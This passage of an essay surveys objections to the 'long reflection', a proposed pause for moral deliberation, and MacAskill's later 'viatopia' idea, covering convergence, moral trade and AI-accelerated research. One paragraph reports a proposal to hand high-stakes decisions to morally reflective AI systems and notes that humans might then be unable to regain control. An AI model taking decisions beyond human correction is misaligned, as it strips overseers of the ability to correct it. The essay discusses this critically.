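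MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that once AI research effort matches human research effort, it could keep growing at least 25-fold per year, while human effort grows about 4% per year. They expect research to speed up most in fields that depend on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, and think AI might outperform people in philosophy and ethics.

A reflection of ten years would answer much of Stocker's second objection. Even an arrangement with a 1% chance of breaking down each year would have a 90% chance of lasting that long. Most people would live to see the restrictions end, and society would have little time to grow attached to a static world.

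However, if AI can fit more thought into each calendar year, it may also fit in more risk. The same systems could invent new weapons, faster probes and better ways to evade the rules. If a decade brought 1,000 years' worth of such inventions, it might also bring 1,000 years' worth of opportunities to break the pause. To avoid this, people would have to speed up philosophy while holding back other technology, which would require close control over how everyone used AI. Stocker's worry about coercion would remain, as would his doubt that a single best future exists.

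People would also struggle to keep up. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare accelerated technological change to living through the past century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If AI systems produced a thousand years of moral argument in a decade, people would still need time to understand it, and political institutions would need time to respond.

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) proposes a way around this limit. People would leave most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that sometimes change their priorities in response to moral arguments, once those systems were aligned, coherent and well tested. This goes further than the limited role MacAskill gave AI in 2018. It would remove the human bottleneck, but people might be unable to regain control if they later disagreed with the result. Even a very short reflection could therefore have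 a permanent outcome that nobody had time to consider properly.

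## Whether reflection would find the best future

Stocker's third question was whether people could discover the way to the best future through a long reflection, if they managed to start and sustain one. He was doubtful because people couldn't expect to solve moral philosophy "in a vacuum" and because, according to the essay's abstract, there may be no single, objectively best future to discover.

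If people think badly about ethics when they are cut off from ordinary life, as the complaint about the vacuum holds, the proposers could redesign the period. No redesign would help if there is no best future. People could still make the world safe, hold the pause and argue for 10,000 years, so the reflection would be possible, but they would be looking for something that does not exist. Doubt about whether a best future exists supports the word "pointless" in Stocker's verdict, while his doubts about coercion and endurance support "impossible".

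### Thinking in a vacuum

The abstract suggests that moral philosophy may have to be "situated", which presumably means that people must do it from within the circumstances that raise moral problems. Someone who has never been poor, ill or under another person's power may find it hard to judge what others owe to people who are. The blogger of *Reading List Preview* similarly worried that nobody can tell whether another culture's moral outlook is mistaken without talking to its members and seeing things as they do, so the reflection can't be only an armchair exercise. The blogger even wondered whether it would require reviving extinct Stone Age cultures and creating new ones.

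A Forum writer called Larks made a longer argument in 2022, using passages from MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, published that year. Larks starts with the pressures that reward accurate thinking. A tribe that deceives itself too much can no longer hunt, an inward-looking state loses wars, and a firm that misunderstands its customers loses money. The long reflection would remove much of this pressure, because it would involve little or no war, limits on population and no settlement of space.

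Larks then considers which ideas would spread. Some spread because they are true or useful. Others spread because they are fun to believe, make the believer look good, help a group demand resources, or bring social penalties on anyone who rejects them. Practical failure normally limits the second kind. Without that check, Larks expects an idea's appeal to matter more than its truth, even though many people would be trying to choose their ideas rationally.

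The last step concerns economic growth, which lets most people become better off without taking anything from anyone else. When growth stops, one person can gain only if another loses, so people put their effort into political struggle over shares. Moral arguments are useful in such a struggle, but the people making them start from the conclusion that they deserve more. A society that had stopped growing in order to do moral philosophy might therefore produce mostly moral propaganda.

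Larks's historical evidence is thin. Larks knows of no great advance that Japan made during its centuries of isolation, and thinks political fashions are more entrenched in modern universities than in business because academic careers depend on colleagues' opinions. Neither example compares how well people reasoned about ethics with and without competition.

Competition also rewards a different kind of accuracy from the kind the reflection needs. Slave-owning societies won wars and traded profitably for centuries, and their success did nothing to correct their belief in slavery. Larks anticipates this objection and gives two replies. He argues that some moral truths may depend closely on facts, so that people learn the value of autonomy partly by seeing what happens when others are free to choose. He also argues that practical work trains habits, such as following a chain of logic and listening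 to new arguments, that people can then use in philosophy. Both replies are plausible, but they show only that a reflective society should keep plenty of demanding practical work, not that it needs war or a race for territory.

Larks acknowledges that the proposal may not prohibit growth, and attacks a harsh version that future generations might adopt. The proposers can reject that version. Ord expects progress to continue in most areas, and people whose incomes are rising have less reason to fight over their share. But a society that cannot leave its solar system will eventually run into limits. Energy use that grew by 2% a year, instead of 0.1%, could overheat the Earth in about 430 years. Larks's argument about stagnation might not apply to a reflection of a few centuries, but a society that reflected for 10,000 years would have to find a way to grow without using ever more energy.

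Larks concludes that moral reflection should take place alongside economic growth and the settlement of other galaxies. A reader who commented on *For A Deep Reflection* reached much the same view by arguing that each step in an argument might be wrong, so a long argument that nobody checks against the world is likely to contain a mistake. If every step had a 99% chance of being sound, an argument of 100 steps would have only a 37% chance of being sound throughout. The reader suggested going out and trying things. That works when a failed trial can be undone, but it might be impossible to call back settlers who left for another galaxy with a serious moral error. MacAskill proposed waiting because of this danger.

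Commenting on Larks's essay, Lukas Gloor suggested that living in a safe world might change people's values. People who devote themselves to helping others often do so out of a kind of desperation about the state of the world. During a long reflection, the most serious problems would already be solved or on hold. With no morally urgent causes, fewer people would build their identities around one. Gloor considered this neither good nor bad in itself, but it means that the designers of a reflection would influence its conclusions just by making its participants comfortable.

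### Experiments in living

The period MacAskill describes in his book is less of a vacuum than Stocker's phrase suggests. MacAskill wants cultural and intellectual diversity to increase, so that societies can try different ways of living, and he wants fairly free migration between them. When people leave one society for another, that is some evidence that the new one is better for them. He doesn't treat faster growth or a higher birth rate as a sign of moral superiority. He would also discourage lying and brainwashing, especially by people in political office.

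Larks agrees that migration is informative, because moving is hard and people don't do it just to express an opinion. But a society can be pleasant because others bear some of its burdens. Suppose one society raises many children, and a slightly happier one raises none and takes in emigrants from the first. The childless society would do better on migration figures, though it would soon disappear without those immigrants.

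MacAskill's other safeguards may also interfere with the test. He wants to prevent any culture from becoming powerful enough to conquer the rest, and suggests that this could require international limits on countries' populations. The most attractive countries would reach their limits first and have to turn people away, so migration would stop providing evidence about them. Larks adds that people might rush to enter before a limit took effect. MacAskill compares such limits to antitrust law, but that law allows a company to become a monopoly by making better products and forbids only unfair methods. By the same reasoning, a country that grew because people wanted to live there would have done nothing wrong.

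Investigators could correct for some of this by looking at birth rates and transfers of wealth as well as migration. A more serious limitation is that migration mainly shows what migrants want for themselves. A society that treated animals cruelly, or created digital workers who could not leave, might be very popular with the people who moved there. Such experiments would answer part of Stocker's complaint, because people would learn from life as well as from argument, but they would do less to uncover moral errors whose victims cannot move.

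### If there is no single best future

Stocker's doubt has different consequences in each of the cases Ord allowed for: moral truth, agreement without truth, and lasting disagreement.

If moral realism is true and careful thinkers tend towards the truth, there is a definite answer for the reflection to find. Even then, there might not be one best future. The philosopher Ruth Chang has argued that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't exactly equal. A civilisation devoted to art and one devoted to discovery might be on a par. A tiny improvement to one doesn't seem to make it the better choice, as it would if they were exactly equal. People could then know the whole moral truth and still have to pick. The reflection would still have a point, since all the futures they were choosing between might be excellent.

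If there is no moral truth but people would still converge, the abstract's word "objectively" no longer fits, but people would still learn from the reflection what they would want if they were better informed. *For A Deep Reflection* defends the idea on these grounds, arguing that a person can think carefully about how to make the universe beautiful without believing that beauty is objective. Gloor's point about urgent causes raises a problem for this defense. If a comfortable society and a struggling one would converge on different values, no moral fact would make one result correct, and people would have to decide which kind of society should do the reflecting.

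If disagreement lasts, each moral view has its own best future, and these can be very far apart. *For A Deep Reflection* gives an example from population ethics, the study of how to compare futures with different numbers of people. Totalism adds up everyone's welfare. Critical-level views count only how far each life is above or below some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and a civilisation creates a million people whose welfare is 0.5 each:

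Value according to totalism: 1,000,000 × 0.5 = +500,000

Value according to the critical-level view: 1,000,000 × (0.5 − 1) = −500,000

The same act is a great achievement on one view and a disaster on the other, and a longer debate might only make both sides more certain.

The reflection could be worthwhile even if people never agreed on the best future, because they may still agree that some futures are terrible. If it exposed one error as bad as Aristotle's defence of slavery before people spread that error across the galaxy, it would have been worth a great deal. Ord invites the objection that lasting disagreement would make the reflection pointless by making a final answer its ultimate aim. But the objection assumes that only a single best answer could justify the effort.

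### Whether agreement would be evidence of truth

People in a long reflection would want to know which of these situations they were in. MacAskill told Lucas Perry, in a passage MichaelA quotes, that if there is a correct moral view, he hopes very well-informed people with vast amounts of time would converge on it. If they didn't, he would be more doubtful that there is a fact of the matter.

The philosopher Michael Huemer instead infers moral truth from agreement. Very different cultures have moved towards liberal values, and he thinks the best explanation is that people have come to recognise that liberalism is objectively correct. In an Oxford doctoral thesis, *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, Cofnas (2020) offers an explanation that doesn't need moral truth. Many people adopt liberal values out of self-interest. As societies grow richer and more advanced,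 they also become better at suppressing violence and make it easier for people to empathise with each other, which encourages liberalism too. Cofnas argues that moral beliefs based on empathy are products of evolution, which had no tendency to favour true moral beliefs. He concludes that convergence on liberalism, taken alone, supports neither moral realism nor antirealism.

This doesn't show that liberal values are mistaken, because people can come to hold a correct view for selfish reasons. The step about empathy also depends on a wider evolutionary argument that moral realists dispute. But the thesis makes agreement after a long reflection harder to interpret. The participants would be rich, safe and in close contact, conditions that Cofnas expects to produce liberal agreement whether or not liberalism is true.

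Some made-up numbers show how little people might learn. Suppose someone gives moral realism a 50% chance, and expects agreement with 80% probability if realism is true and 60% if it is false. After seeing agreement, they should raise their confidence in realism to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 57%.

If people failed to agree, the figure would fall to 33%. On these assumptions, MacAskill is right to treat disagreement as evidence against moral truth, but agreement should change his mind much less.

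### How likely agreement is

MacAskill has since come to doubt that most people would agree. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse think it unlikely that most people with power would find the right view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it, even under fairly good conditions, with no barrier such as extinction or an early lock-in.

They see today's moral agreement as weak evidence that people would still agree after much more reflection. People with different moral views all value health and wealth, largely because these help with almost any goal. Pressure to conform also hides disagreement and sometimes removes it. In 1890, under pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. People have also done very little moral reflection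 so far. Two walkers who set off from the same place will still be close together after 10 metres, whichever way they go, but after 100 miles even a slight difference in direction will have taken them far apart.

Past moral progress does not reassure MacAskill and Moorhouse much either. People judge history by modern values, so history naturally seems to have been heading towards them. Much of that progress also happened because mistreated groups protested and organised. The chickens that people now kill, some 200 million a day, cannot do either, and nor can people who don't yet exist or digital minds designed never to complain.

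If moral realism is true, people are more likely to end up with the same moral beliefs, but most of them may find the truth strange and unwelcome. If moral beliefs automatically motivate people, some will avoid learning anything that would require a large sacrifice. If they don't, people may accept the truth and carry on as before, like someone who agrees that they ought to give to charity but never does. If realism is false, what morality requires is closer to what people want, but nothing makes different people's views converge. Even two committed utilitarians would have to agree on what pleasure is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently and which experiences are best. They would also have to choose how to reflect, including how much to trust their intuitions and how far to depart from their initial views.

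Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad logic, but people might not ask them for anything more. Politicians pick advisers who share their outlook and can help them act on it, and the owners of AI systems might do the same.

Much of this pessimism depends on the assumption that only a narrow range of futures would capture most of the value humanity could achieve. MacAskill and Moorhouse defend this claim in an earlier essay. If they are right, two groups that agree on nearly everything could still each regard the other's ideal future as a huge loss. But if many quite different futures would be almost as good as the best one, rough agreement would be enough, and it would matter little whether there was a single best future.

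### Sharing the future between moral views

If disagreement lasts, Ord would reconcile the remaining views as well as possible. According to *Reading List Preview*, an endnote in Ord's book discusses deals in which different worldviews divide up the galaxies. Neither these deals nor MacAskill's 2018 idea of dividing the universe and then trading requires a single best future, so Stocker's doubt does not count against them.

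*Convergence and Compromise* explains why trade could achieve more than division alone. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia and a minority wants as much total happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups could also share the same resources. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might create a society whose members were both blissful and wise.

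Trade helps less when groups want all the same resources for incompatible purposes. Two groups that each want to fill the universe with worship of their own god have little to offer one another, even though their values look similar from outside. The result then depends mostly on how much each group owned at the start. If only a few people hold power, perhaps none of them will hold the correct view, and nobody will bargain for it. A majority could also vote to ban something that only a minority values. The blog *Reading List Preview* raises a related concern about exclusion, that people who had spent a long time reflecting would lose sympathy with those who disagreed and blame the disagreement on a lack of reflection.

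Threats could ruin the compromise. Someone who cares nothing for animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless an animal lover hands over resources. If suffering weighs more heavily than happiness, even a small share of resources spent carrying out such threats could cancel most of the good in the future. MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that the system would be stable. Compromise therefore answers Stocker's doubt about a best future, but it needs the strong, lasting enforcement that he doubted humanity could achieve safely.

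They still consider partial agreement combined with trade the most realistic route to a near-best future. MacAskill once estimated that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. After working through these arguments, he raised his estimate to 5–10%.

### What viatopia keeps from the long reflection

In *Viatopia*, MacAskill no longer makes the long reflection the main goal. He keeps its concern with safety, open options and careful thought about values, and adds material abundance, scientific knowledge and the ability to gain from trade. A society with all of these would not much resemble the stagnant one that Larks criticised. It would not need to finish working out the ideal future, as long as it was well placed to steer towards one.

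In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the Forum version of the essay, MacAskill (2026) also drops the requirement that the period be long, because AI could speed up the thinking. A footnote there defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome", meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A society with a 60% chance of such an outcome and a 40% chance of a worthless future would qualify. The definition works even if several futures tie for best, but it requires a way to rank futures and measure how much better one is than another. MacAskill offers a looser version for moral theories that reject such measurements.

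He also mentions Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which many communities pursue their own ideals and anyone may leave, as another possible viatopia. A Forum reader, Simon, suggested keeping many types of civilisation and giving those with higher welfare an advantage in competition. This would preserve some of the selection that Larks values while steering it towards people's welfare, but everyone would first have to agree on how to measure welfare.

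Wei Dai raised a similar problem about MacAskill's hope that better arguments would win over time. People disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and Dai thinks most people lack the ability and the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values. They also use moral positions to gain status, and rarely admit it because admitting it would lower their status. *The Long (Self-)Correction*, an online post about how unready humans are for powerful technology, adds that people have no workable moral framework, are bad at philosophy and don't realise how bad they are. More time would not necessarily fix any of these problems. Dai thinks solving them would require at least a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy, one so convincing that everyone eventually accepted it.
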